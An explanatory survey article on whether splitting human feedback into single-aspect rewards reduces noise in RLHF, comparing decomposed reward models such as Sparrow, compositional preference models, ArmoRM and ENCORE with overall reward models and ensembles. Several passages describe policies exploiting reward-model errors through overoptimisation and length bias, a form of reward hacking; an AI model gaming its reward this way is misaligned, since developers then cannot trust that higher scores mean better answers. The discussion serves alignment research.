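# Does splitting human feedback into single-aspect rewards reduce noise? Decomposed preference objectives and reward-model ensembles

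## How judgements become a reward, and where noise enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Raters compare answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their verdicts by giving each answer a numerical score. Developers then adjust the language model, called the policy, so that its answers score higher.

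A rater usually compares two answers and says which is better overall. These judgements are noisy, and researchers have proposed different ways to reduce the noise. Some use decomposition, which replaces the overall judgement with several narrower ones, such as factuality or relevance, and trains a reward model for each. Others keep the overall judgement and collect more of it, or train several reward models on it and average their scores. Whether decomposition reduces noise more than these other methods depends a good deal on where in the process the noise arises and what counts as noise.

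*A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces RLHF from a proposal by Paul Christiano and others, through experiments on translation and summarisation, to general-purpose assistants. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers first fine-tune a model on example answers, use RLHF for qualities that are hard to quantify, and add another kind of reinforcement learning where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics.

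### From pairs of answers to a score

Each training example consists of a prompt x, the answer a rater chose and the answer the rater rejected. The reward model r takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. To connect numbers with choices, researchers usually turn to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In the form that Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) give in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

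P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training consists in finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of the loss

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss on a pair is about 0.05 if the model scores the chosen answer 3 points above the rejected one, and about 3.05 if it scores it 3 points below. In some other datasets, raters score each answer separately, say from 0 to 4, and the reward model learns to predict that rating.

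The Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt gives an equivalent reward, even if that amount varies from prompt to prompt. If one reward model gives a response a raw score of 7 and another gives it 5, the two may therefore still agree on how much better or worse it is than other responses.

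The formula also converts disagreement among raters into the size of the gap. If 90 raters in 100 prefer A, the best-fitting gap is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. If one label in five is then flipped at random, the split becomes 74 to 26 and the gap shrinks to about 1.05, but A remains ahead. Random error of this sort flattens the reward and, in a finite dataset, makes it less certain, but does not push it in any particular direction.

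In practice, reward models seem to reflect disagreement among raters rather poorly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained Bradley–Terry models on two human datasets and found that the predicted reward gaps were similar whether raters split or agreed on a pair. This held even when they trained on every individual vote instead of the majority verdict.

### Training against the score

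Once the reward model exists, the policy generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Unchecked, this drifts towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π₀, and train the policy π to maximise the average of

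r(x, a) − β log[π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)]

over its own answers a. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model would seldom have given. An answer ten times as probable under π as under π₀ costs 2.3β points of reward, so β fixes the price of departure. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, give two reasons for paying it: the learned reward becomes a worse guide to true quality as the policy moves away, and the starting model has abilities that the reward does not measure.

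Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, draws several answers to the same prompt and scores them all. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and, usually, dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

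Best-of-n selection applies a similar pressure without training. The policy generates n answers, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring answer is kept. A standard formula, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, gives the distance from the starting model, which is about 1.8 for the best of 16. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, had to raise n to 405 to reach a distance of 5. The method suits experiments because n controls how hard one optimises.

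Both procedures select for errors along with quality. If a reward model scores sixteen equally good answers with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will overstate that answer's quality by about 1.8 points on average. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan show how such errors can do harm in a toy problem where a policy divides its choices among three options and sees only noisy estimates of their rewards. In 39% of 1,000 simulated draws, optimising on the estimates left the policy worse off than choosing at random. That percentage depends on the error sizes they chose, but the example shows that noise that is harmless on average can do harm when a policy is optimised for the highest score.

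### Noise and bias

A reward model's score can be written as q + b + e, where q is the quality one would like to measure, b is bias, the error that any similar rater or model would make, and e is noise, the error that would have been different with another rater, on another day or in another training run. Averaging over many raters and runs brings e towards zero if the errors are reasonably independent, but it doesn't change b. More data of the same kind therefore only makes one more confident in a biased score.

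Raters contribute to e whenever they disagree with one another or with their own earlier judgements, and training contributes too. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and had them score the same answers on a scale from 1 to 20. Across the four parts of RewardBench, a standard test set of answer pairs, the median variance of the better answer's score was between 3.8 and 5.1, a standard deviation of about 2. Part of that spread is harmless, since one model may score everything higher than another. The variance of the gap between the better and worse answers' scores is therefore more informative. It averaged 2.37 on ordinary chat but only 0.09 on reasoning problems.

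Such differences affect which answers win. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which studied models that are small by today's standards, two reward models built on separately pretrained language models disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Models that shared a pretrained base agreed considerably more often, though some of that agreement may have been shared error. An error specific to one pretrained base counts as noise when averaging over models with many different bases, but as bias when all the models share that base.

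Length is the familiar example of bias. Longer answers tend to be more helpful, and Wang, Dong and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on binary choices may learn to reward length itself. Ten reward models trained on the same choices would be liable to learn the same bias. Presentation order may be another example. In the comparisons that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the second answer won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or raters may favour what they read last. If raters do favour the last answer, hiring more of them to read in the same order would not help, but swapping the order for half of them would.

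### How far raters agree

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. When verdicts are graded on a scale, researchers weight each disagreement by the square of its size. On a scale from 0 to 4, a disagreement between 0 and 4 therefore counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1.

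Zhang, Wang and colleagues computed the weighted kappa for two datasets, keeping every vote. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and could prefer one answer, slightly or strongly, or call a tie. The kappa was 0.268, so the squared disagreement was 73% of what chance would give. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored the helpfulness of each answer, and the difference between the two scores stands in for a preference. The kappa there was 0.389. Raters split over which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving aside cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

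Other published agreement figures are much higher, mostly because of filtering. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues began with a kappa of 0.489 for direct comparisons. They then kept the three votes closest to one another on each pair, dropped pairs where even those three were far apart, and finally dropped pairs whose average was zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) followed much the same procedure for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a larger dataset with specialist raters, but kept the zero-average pairs when they computed agreement.

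| Dataset | Votes included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | All | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, differences in helpfulness ratings | All | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | All | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Three closest votes, wide splits removed | 0.843 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | As above, zero averages also removed | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Three closest votes, wide splits removed | 0.890 |

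Discarding the votes that disagree necessarily raises agreement. The filtered data may well be better to train on, but the 0.89 figure does not measure how reliably people judge answers. A comparison between overall and single-aspect labels has to use agreement figures from before filtering for both.

Much of the disagreement is about whether two answers differ enough to prefer one. In a small test for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five raters compared 120 pairs of answers to twenty prompts. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.47 on a related statistic called Krippendorff's alpha, after a sixth rater who agreed less with the others was excluded. In 63% of the disagreements, one rater called a tie and the other preferred one answer. Where both raters preferred one answer, the average kappa was 0.68.

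People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied whether users like answers that draw on stored personal information, had ten participants judge a total of 75 pairs again after three days without seeing their first verdicts. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. They did so for 34 of the 46 strong preferences and 17 of the 29 slight ones. If a rater has a real favourite in each pair and picks it with probability p each time, the chance of choosing the same answer twice is p² + (1 − p)², and 68% corresponds to p = 0.8. On that simple model, a single verdict misses the rater's favourite one time in five. However, the sample is very small, and even if all 75 judgements are treated as independent, the true rate of agreement could lie between about 57% and 78%. People's views on whether an assistant should mention their private lives may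 also be unusually changeable.

### Is all disagreement error?

Disagreement between raters is noise only if there was a right answer for some of them to miss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues doubt that there was one in most of the disagreements they examined. They sorted samples of split verdicts by cause and concluded that over 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or a prompt open to more than one reading. Differences over length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in an answer played a part in 14% and 24%. The percentages are rough, because a case could have more than one cause and the researchers agreed only moderately when assigning them (kappa just under 0.6).

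Averaging such verdicts still gives the average taste of the raters. A rater's departure from that average behaves like noise if the average is the target, but if the target is what a particular user wants, the departure is information that averaging discards.

Raters also disagree more on some pairs than on others. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give two examples. In the first, an assistant moves a meeting to 2 PM when the user asked for 10 AM, and hardly anyone could pick the wrong answer. In the second, raters choose between practical help and sympathy, and both answers are reasonable. The researchers conclude that a correction which assumes one error rate for the whole dataset will go wrong. Their own method assumes that each item has a true label which feedback sometimes flips. That assumption seems right for the meeting, but it is harder to say what the true label would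 be for the choice between help and sympathy.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the more basic objection that some annotations may reflect no stable preference. They cite survey research in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Survey researchers call a response from someone with no opinion a non-attitude. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. It carries some information, but a different wording might have produced a different verdict. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 0 to 100, one rater gave the same exchange ("Hello" and a stock greeting in reply) scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

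The researchers then classified 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had scored identical content at least 15 points apart, and judged 25 of them (57%) to be non-attitudes. They had selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the 57% does not estimate the share of non-attitudes in preference data generally. The same rater also gave scores at least 15 points apart to 20% of near-duplicate items in PRISM and to 36% of loosely similar items in a second dataset on harmful prompts. These rates are a better guide to prevalence, but neither dataset's scores are choices between two answers, and the researchers acknowledge that people probably do hold stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

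Pure non-attitudes would do limited damage to a Bradley–Terry model. Random verdicts pull the gap between the two answers' scores towards zero, which wastes data but favours neither answer. The evidence that inconsistency leans one way is more troubling. In the dataset on harmful prompts, the less consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Error that leans one way is at least partly bias, and averaging over the same pool of raters will not remove it. A retest would also miss a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring" when the developer meant "informative", because that rater's verdicts may be perfectly consistent.

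### Two ways of having several reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained to predict the same judgement, with a different random seed, data sample or pretrained base for each. All members estimate the same quantity, so if two of them give different gaps between the scores of two answers, at least one is wrong. Averaging the members' scores is meant to cancel these errors.

Decomposition also produces several scores, but each measures a different aspect of the answer. A factuality score and a relevance score for one answer can differ widely and both be correct, since an answer may be accurate and beside the point. Combining the scores requires deciding how much each aspect matters. The rule for combining them is called aggregation, or scalarisation. A plain average is one such rule, and it weights all aspects equally. One could also use both designs together by training an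 ensemble for each aspect.

The term "single-objective" has two meanings in the literature on reward models. Zhang, Liu and colleagues use it for a model that learns from overall verdicts, in contrast to one that scores correctness, verbosity and other attributes separately. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, use it for a model of helpfulness alone or of harmlessness alone, in contrast to one trained on both kinds of data together. They report that mixed training often does worse than "single-objective" training, which, if anything, favours separate models for separate aspects. A reader who assumed the first meaning would conclude the opposite. It is clearer to call a model that learns from overall preferences an overall reward model, and one that scores a single named quality a single-aspect reward model.

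## The case for a separate reward for each aspect

A rater who compares two answers judges how accurate, clear and concise each one is, and also decides how much each quality matters. Two raters may agree on these judgments and still choose different answers, because one cares more about accuracy and the other about brevity. The overall verdict records only which answer each rater chose. If the developer instead asks which answer is more accurate, raters don't have to weigh accuracy against other qualities, so that source of disagreement should disappear.

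Ghafouri and colleagues say that "helpfulness" involves trade-offs that raters weigh according to their own values. They add that if raters merely read the word differently, the developer should improve the question, and naming a single aspect is one way to do so. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) likewise lists accuracy, conciseness, empathy and tone as qualities that raters may weigh differently, but its remedy is to keep each rater's labels and train reward models that represent a spread of preferences. The argument for decomposition also supports Fine-Grained RLHF and MORLAIF, which train on separate judgements of separate qualities, and rubric rewards, where a judge model marks a checklist one item at a time.

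### A worked example

Suppose answer A leads answer B by 2 points on accuracy, B leads A by 2 points on concision, and every rater sees this. A rater who puts weight w on accuracy and 1 − w on concision then perceives an overall gap of

2w − 2(1 − w) = 4w − 2.

Half the raters put a weight of 0.7 on accuracy, which gives a gap of +0.8 in favour of A. The other half put 0.4 on it, which gives −0.4. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these gaps into the following votes.

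| Question | Gap (A minus B) | Votes for the leading answer | Chance that two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, raters with w = 0.7 | +0.8 | 69% for A | 57% |
| Overall, raters with w = 0.4 | −0.4 | 60% for B | 52% |
| Overall, all raters together | +0.8 or −0.4 | 55% for A | 50% |
| Accuracy only | +2 | 88% for A | 79% |
| Concision only | −2 | 88% for B | 79% |

Two raters picked at random agree about half the time on the overall question, but nearly four times in five when they judge either aspect alone.

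These figures assume that response noise, the random error in raters' answers, is the same for every question, which may well be false. If accuracy were so hard to judge that the random error was four times as large, the gap of 2 would have the effect of a gap of 0.5. A would then win 62% of the accuracy votes and raters would agree 53% of the time, barely better than on the overall question. The example also depends on a trade-off between the aspects. If A led by 2 on both, the overall gap would be 2 whatever the weights, and the overall verdict would be as reliable as the verdict on either aspect.

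Agreement is low mainly because the two advantages nearly cancel, and differences in weighing contribute little. If every rater used the average weight of 0.55, the overall gap would be 0.2, A would still win 55% of the votes, and agreement would still be about 50%. Weighing matters more when raters' weights differ more. With weights of 0.9 and 0.2, a rater who judged the pair twice would give the same verdict 68% of the time on average, but two random raters would still agree only 50% of the time.

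Higher agreement doesn't guarantee a more precise reward either. Suppose all raters use the average weight and a developer can collect 200 votes on this pair. With 200 overall votes, the estimate of the overall gap has a standard error of about 0.14. With 100 votes on each aspect, combined at weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the standard error is about 0.22. A lopsided vote makes it clear which answer is ahead but gives a less precise estimate of the gap. With separate votes, though, the developer can estimate both gaps and apply different weights later.

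Under decomposition the developer chooses the weights, instead of each rater doing so privately, and can apply the same choice to every answer.

### Narrow questions and missing aspects

Even a narrow question may contain a trade-off. Judging "accuracy", for instance, can require weighing one serious error against several trivial ones. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) describes such a case in a text-labelling task with nine criteria. One criterion covered two kinds of evidence, and strict annotators accepted only verifiable proof while permissive ones also accepted implicit signals. Experts split the criterion in two, but the instability moved elsewhere in the scheme. One of the revised criteria was broader and more subjective because it merged two previously separate signals.

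The chosen aspects also have to cover most of what people care about. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), a study of speech judgements, a statistical model using people's votes on five dimensions predicted the majority's overall preference 92.1% of the time. It did no better than a simpler model that gave the five dimensions equal weight. The high accuracy is encouraging for decomposition, although the researchers caution that it does not show the list to be complete. People's overall impressions may also have shaped their votes on the dimensions, which would make the overall preference easy to predict from those votes.

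*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) found a larger gap in other material, where a model of the whole judgement predicted preferences better than a set of explicit criteria. Noisy labels do not seem to be the reason, since one would then expect the gap to depend on how much reviewers disagreed. On papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the whole-judgement model's advantage was nearly the same where reviewers were unanimous (0.136) as where they disagreed (0.125). Some of what people value may therefore be difficult to state as explicit criteria.

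### Scores that people can read and change

Besides lower noise, one advantage that supporters claim for decomposition is that a developer can see why an answer scored well, whereas an overall reward model gives only the total. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, imagine a reward that comes 40% from an answer's helpfulness and 60% from its length. A developer who sees that breakdown will suspect a bias towards long answers, and can set the weight on length to zero without collecting new labels.

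Reweighting also makes it easier to change priorities. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) point out in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* that when safety requirements change, developers who use a fixed reward model normally have to gather new annotations, retrain the reward model and repeat RLHF. With separate scores, they may not need to retrain the reward model, although they still have to train the policy on the new weighted total.

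The other claim is that simpler tasks suit weaker raters. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) argue that "is this text easy to read?" is easier than "is this text preferable?" for a language model to answer and for a person to check. They connect this with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. The claim is plausible for readability or repetition but weaker for factuality, since a rater who knows no medicine cannot verify a medical claim however narrow the question.

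### Sparrow: one question for each rule

DeepMind's Sparrow, a dialogue agent that could search the web, was an early attempt to apply these ideas on a large scale. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for it, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". Raters had two separate tasks. In one, they chose the best of several ways to continue a dialogue. In the other, they tried to get the agent to break a single rule, then recorded whether it had.

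Sparrow's preference reward model learned from raters' choices. Its rule reward model took a dialogue and the text of one rule as input and estimated the probability that the agent had broken that rule. Because the rule was part of the input, one network could cover all the rules. Sparrow thus supplemented overall preferences with narrower judgements about matters that raters might otherwise overlook.

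For reinforcement learning, the researchers averaged the rule scores, put the average and the preference score on comparable scales, and added them, along with automatic rewards for validity and conciseness. To choose among finished answers they multiplied instead:

score = σ(p − p̄) × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(1/n).

Here p is the answer's preference score, p̄ is the average preference score, and qᵢ is the probability that the answer follows rule i. With 23 rules, an answer that has a probability of only 0.01 of following one rule but certainly follows the rest keeps 82% of its score. It would match an average answer that broke no rule if its preference score were about half a point above average.

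Glaese and colleagues tested whether specific rules helped by collecting 1,078 dialogues. In about half, people tried to make the model break a specific rule, and in the rest they tried to make it break one general rule against harmful statements. Other raters then judged all the dialogues against both kinds of rule. They agreed more on whether a dialogue broke any specific harm rule (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53) than on whether it broke the general rule (0.37). The 95% intervals, 0.47 to 0.59 and 0.29 to 0.46, do not overlap.

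This is good evidence that specific questions can produce more consistent answers, but it does not isolate the effect of weighing. The general rule was both broad and vague, since it covered anything that "could be considered harmful". Raters may have agreed more on the specific rules simply because their wording was clearer.

The rule reward model also did better than a general safety classifier at predicting whether a dialogue broke any rule. Its AUC, the probability of ranking a random violation above a random non-violation, was 0.85 against 0.77. With half the training data, the figures were 0.81 and 0.69. However, the rule model received each rule's wording and a separate label for each rule, while the general classifier received one combined label per dialogue, and their training methods differed. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the whole design than for decomposition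 alone.

Sparrow also showed the limits of a list of rules. Of 566 dialogues aimed at the general rule, at least 19 revealed harms that no specific rule covered. When participants tried to make the finished agent break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations, but it improved little on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. Each rule needs its own labels, and the researchers had collected less data on these rules out of concern for the raters' well-being.

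### Compositional preference models: fitted weights

Go and colleagues wanted to keep human preferences as the target without asking people about each aspect. Their compositional preference model works in three steps. A general language model first rates an answer from 1 to 10 on 13 aspects, including factuality, relevance, readability and bias, with a separate prompt for each. The researchers then standardise the ratings so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and add the answer's length as a fourteenth feature. Finally, they fit a logistic regression to human choices between pairs of answers:

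P(A preferred to B) = σ(λ₁d₁ + λ₂d₂ + … + λ₁₄d₁₄),

where dᵢ is A's lead over B on feature i and λᵢ is the fitted weight. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, but training adjusts only 14 weights instead of a whole neural network. The weights describe the raters collectively. In the worked example above, fitting them to everyone's votes would recover roughly the average weighing, and the difference between the two groups would be lost.

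The researchers then tested how well the method withstands overoptimisation, in which a policy raises its reward by exploiting the reward model's errors. They used a separate reward model, trained on more data, as the gold reward, a stand-in for true quality. They labelled pairs of answers with it, then trained both the compositional models and an ordinary overall reward model on those labels. Each of these models selected the best of n answers, and the researchers checked whether the gold reward rose along with the model's own score as n increased. The rank correlations below, from Go and colleagues' appendix, would be 1 if the two always rose together.

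| Reward model | HH-RLHF (assistant dialogues) | SHP (replies to forum posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Aspect ratings by GPT-3.5, n up to 16 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| Aspect ratings by Flan-T5, n up to 256 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Overall reward model built on Flan-T5, n up to 256 | 0.665 | 0.057 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, because they use the same 3-billion-parameter language model and the same range of n. On the forum data, the gold reward had almost no consistent relation to n when selecting by the overall reward model's score. The compositional model did much better, although its score also drifted away from the gold reward as n grew. These are small models from 2023, and the gold reward was also a learned model, so the result shows resistance to one kind of error in one setting.

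It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from the separate aspects. A model with 14 adjustable weights has little room to learn accidental patterns in its training data. When the researchers trained pairs of models on non-overlapping data, the compositional pairs gave consistent scores from about 500 examples onwards, while the overall models stayed inconsistent well beyond that point. This reduced training noise, but a simple model with a single input might do the same.

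An additional experiment comes close to testing this. Another language model, Claude 2, compared the answer each reward model chose as the best of 16 with a random answer from the same 16. On the assistant dialogues, the overall reward model's choice won 58.8% of the time and the compositional model's 74.2%. But the choice of a model using only the "helpfulness" rating, which is itself an overall judgement, won 70.7% of the time. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from prompting a language model for a rating instead of training an overall reward model on 10,000 comparisons. The remaining 3.5 points are about the size of the standard errors, 3.0 and 3.4. On the forum data, the compositional model won 58.0% of the time and the overall model 56.4%, which is well within the margin of error.

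The fitted weights can be inspected, but they are not always easy to interpret. Readability had a weight of +0.184 when GPT-3.5 supplied the ratings, but −0.120 when Flan-T5 did, as if people preferred less readable answers. This is probably because the ratings overlap, so a weight shows what an aspect adds once the others are in the sum rather than directly showing how much people value it.

### ArmoRM: weights that depend on the prompt

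A compositional preference model applies the same weights to every prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues consider this too rigid, because safety should count heavily when a prompt might elicit a dangerous response but hardly at all when a user wants help with mathematics. Their reward model, ArmoRM, therefore calculates new weights for each prompt.

They started with an overall reward model built on the language model Llama-3 8B, froze its network, and fitted a linear regression on top to predict 19 kinds of rating from eight datasets. They preferred ratings to choices because choices discard information. Two responses scored 1 and 5 lead to the same choice as two scored 2 and 3. However, at least two of the 19 ratings are for overall quality rather than a single aspect, and the set includes two ratings of helpfulness because different judges had followed different instructions.

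A small gating network takes the prompt as input and produces 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss on ten preference datasets. ArmoRM's reward for an answer is the weighted sum of the 19 predicted ratings. In the earlier example, the network might give accuracy a weight of 0.7 for a question about a drug dose and 0.4 for a request for a quick reminder, so that A wins in one case and B in the other. The weights can therefore vary between prompts, but two raters who weigh the same prompt differently still contribute to one average.

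Length turned out to be a problem that reweighting alone could not solve. Most of the 19 ratings rose with an answer's verbosity, so any set of non-negative weights would have produced a reward that favoured long answers. The researchers corrected each rating before adding it:

corrected rating = rating − λ × verbosity rating,

with λ chosen for each rating so that the corrected version no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. Being able to adjust an aspect called "verbosity" does not help much if the same bias has entered the aspects called "helpfulness" and "correctness". Having a verbosity rating did, however, make it possible to find and subtract the bias.

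On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the overall reward model it was built on. The gains came mainly from difficult chat (76.8 against 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 against 86.4), while ArmoRM did slightly worse on ordinary chat (96.9 against 99.4). ArmoRM was also trained on additional ratings and preference data, which may explain part of the improvement. The researchers did not compare it with an overall model given the same additional training.

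### Safety rules in 2026

With a gating network, separate scores lose some of the readability that made them attractive, because a developer can see the weights for a given prompt but can't easily tell why the network produced them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *ENCORE* and propose a simpler method for safety. They had a 70-billion-parameter model rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on ten rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and trained a smaller model to predict the ratings. They found that when a rule's ratings were spread more evenly over the scale, they were less accurate at identifying the answer people preferred. Across the ten rules, the correlation between accuracy and this spread, measured as entropy, was −0.93.

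ENCORE therefore gives each rule a weight proportional to e^(−H/2), where H is the entropy of its ratings. A rule with an entropy 1 unit lower than another's gets about 1.65 times the weight. Calculating the weights requires no further labels or training, and anyone can read them. On RewardBench's safety questions, the results with the main base model were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall reward model | 82.7% |
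| Ten rules, equal weights | 85.5% |
| Ten rules, gating network | 86.0% |
| Ten rules, ENCORE weights | 88.5% |

Here separate rules beat the overall model even with equal weights. With a second base model, equal weights gave 77.7%, below the 79.3% of an existing overall reward model, while ENCORE reached 83.1%. Evidently, how the scores are combined can determine whether decomposition helps. The rule-based models also learned from a much larger language model's ratings, whereas the overall models learned from preference labels, so part of the difference may come from the larger model's ratings.

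Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues also use Sparrow's idea of giving a reward model its rules in writing. Their model reads a conversation and a whole list of safety rules, which the developer can edit, and returns one safety score. For training, they had language models write stricter and more lenient versions of rules for existing conversations, so they needed no new human labels. On CoSApien, a test whose safety rules vary by setting, the model's F1 score, which balances missed violations against false alarms, was 94.6%, compared with 86.9% for the best of the other models they tested.

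They also checked whether editing the list changed the verdicts. With strict rules, the model called 84.3% of the violations in one test unsafe. Deleting the relevant rule lowered that figure by only 12.5 percentage points, while replacing the rule with one that explicitly permitted the content lowered it by 70.8 points. In both cases, verdicts on other kinds of content changed by 4 points or less. A developer can thus alter the reward without new labels, but deleting a rule does not fully remove its effect, because the model still applies common safety norms it learned in training.

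## The case for keeping one overall judgement

Compositional preference models, ArmoRM and ENCORE all produce several scores and then combine them into one number, and the policy is trained only on that number. An overall reward model learns such a number directly. Its defenders argue that splitting the judgement adds nothing in theory, that raters weigh aspects better than a formula does, and that overall labels are much easier to get.

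### One reward function either way

Take k single-aspect rewards with fixed weights and define

R(x, a) = w₁r₁(x, a) + … + wₖrₖ(x, a).

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so for any policy

average of R = w₁ × (average of r₁) + … + wₖ × (average of rₖ).

Training on the weighted aspects is therefore the same as training on the single reward R, and the KL penalty doesn't change. This also holds for ArmoRM, whose weights vary with the prompt, because the weighted total is still a function of the prompt and the answer. Sparrow multiplies its scores, but the result is still one number per answer, which a single reward model could in principle learn.

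In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider objectives that rank policies by their average scores on several rewards. They prove that a single reward can put all policies in the same order only if the objective amounts to a fixed weighted sum of those scores. Suppose one policy always gives answers that score 10 on accuracy and 0 on safety, a second does the reverse, and a third does each half the time. A rule that maximises the lower of the two averages puts the third policy first, because its lower average is 5 and the others' are 0. Under any single reward, the third policy's average lies midway between the other two, so it can't beat both. The same problem arises for a rule that maximises helpfulness while keeping average safety above a threshold. This gives developers a reason to keep the rewards separate if they want such a rule, but not if they simply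 add the rewards up.

The equivalence concerns what a reward can express, whereas noise affects how well a model learns it. Two methods that can both represent R may therefore estimate it differently from a limited number of noisy labels. This doesn't settle which method learns better. Go and colleagues' 14 weights became stable with far less data than a whole network did, but in the worked example with 200 votes, asking the overall question gave the more precise estimate of the overall gap.

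### Who does the weighing

A rater who compares whole answers can weigh the aspects differently for each prompt, without a gating network. The rater can also recognise when the value of one aspect depends on another. A fluent, well-organised answer to the wrong question is nearly worthless, but a weighted sum would still reward its fluency.

A developer who combines separate scores has to put all this into a formula or learn it from data. ArmoRM and the compositional preference models both used overall preferences to learn how much each aspect should count, so they still relied on the overall judgement.

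However, pooling overall judgements also imposes an implicit rule for combining them. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that when raters judge by different standards, Bradley–Terry training in effect applies a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks answers by how often they beat others. If 60 of 100 raters slightly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B, A ranks higher, even if B has the higher average value. Even if raters weigh each case sensibly, the combined ranking may reflect none of their weightings.

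Aspects can also guide a judgement without becoming separate rewards. For example, a rater or judge model can read a whole checklist and return one verdict. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had language models describe each comparison for the raters, including the qualities a good answer should have and a guideline for that prompt. Raters then gave a single verdict. To test how useful this help was, the researchers added newly checked pairs to the training data of a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks.

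| What raters had | Average score afterwards |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, plus the description | 72.1 |
| The same, plus a full protocol and tools such as web search | 74.2 |

Models trained beforehand on the three different sets of pairs had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the description's benefit of 0.7 points may be mostly due to chance. The full protocol's benefit is too large to be mostly due to chance, which suggests that letting raters check facts helps more than listing the qualities they should look for.

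### Plentiful labels and scarce ones

An overall label requires only a choice between two answers, and sometimes people have already made that choice for another purpose. *WorldPM* (2025) builds its training pairs from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora by taking two replies to the same post and treating the one with more net upvotes as the chosen answer.

Good aspect ratings are harder to find. Zhang, Liu and colleagues note that the two large sets, UltraFeedback with 240,000 rated answers and Prometheus with 200,000, got their ratings mainly from GPT models, whose biases a reward model may inherit. HelpSteer2 has human ratings, but only for about 20,000 answers, because collecting them took several layers of human checking. In their tests, a 2-billion-parameter model scored 55.8 on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer2 and 50.6 when trained on UltraFeedback. But a 7-billion-parameter model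 scored 66.0 with HelpSteer2 and 76.3 with UltraFeedback, so a large set of machine ratings can evidently be more useful than a small set of human ones.

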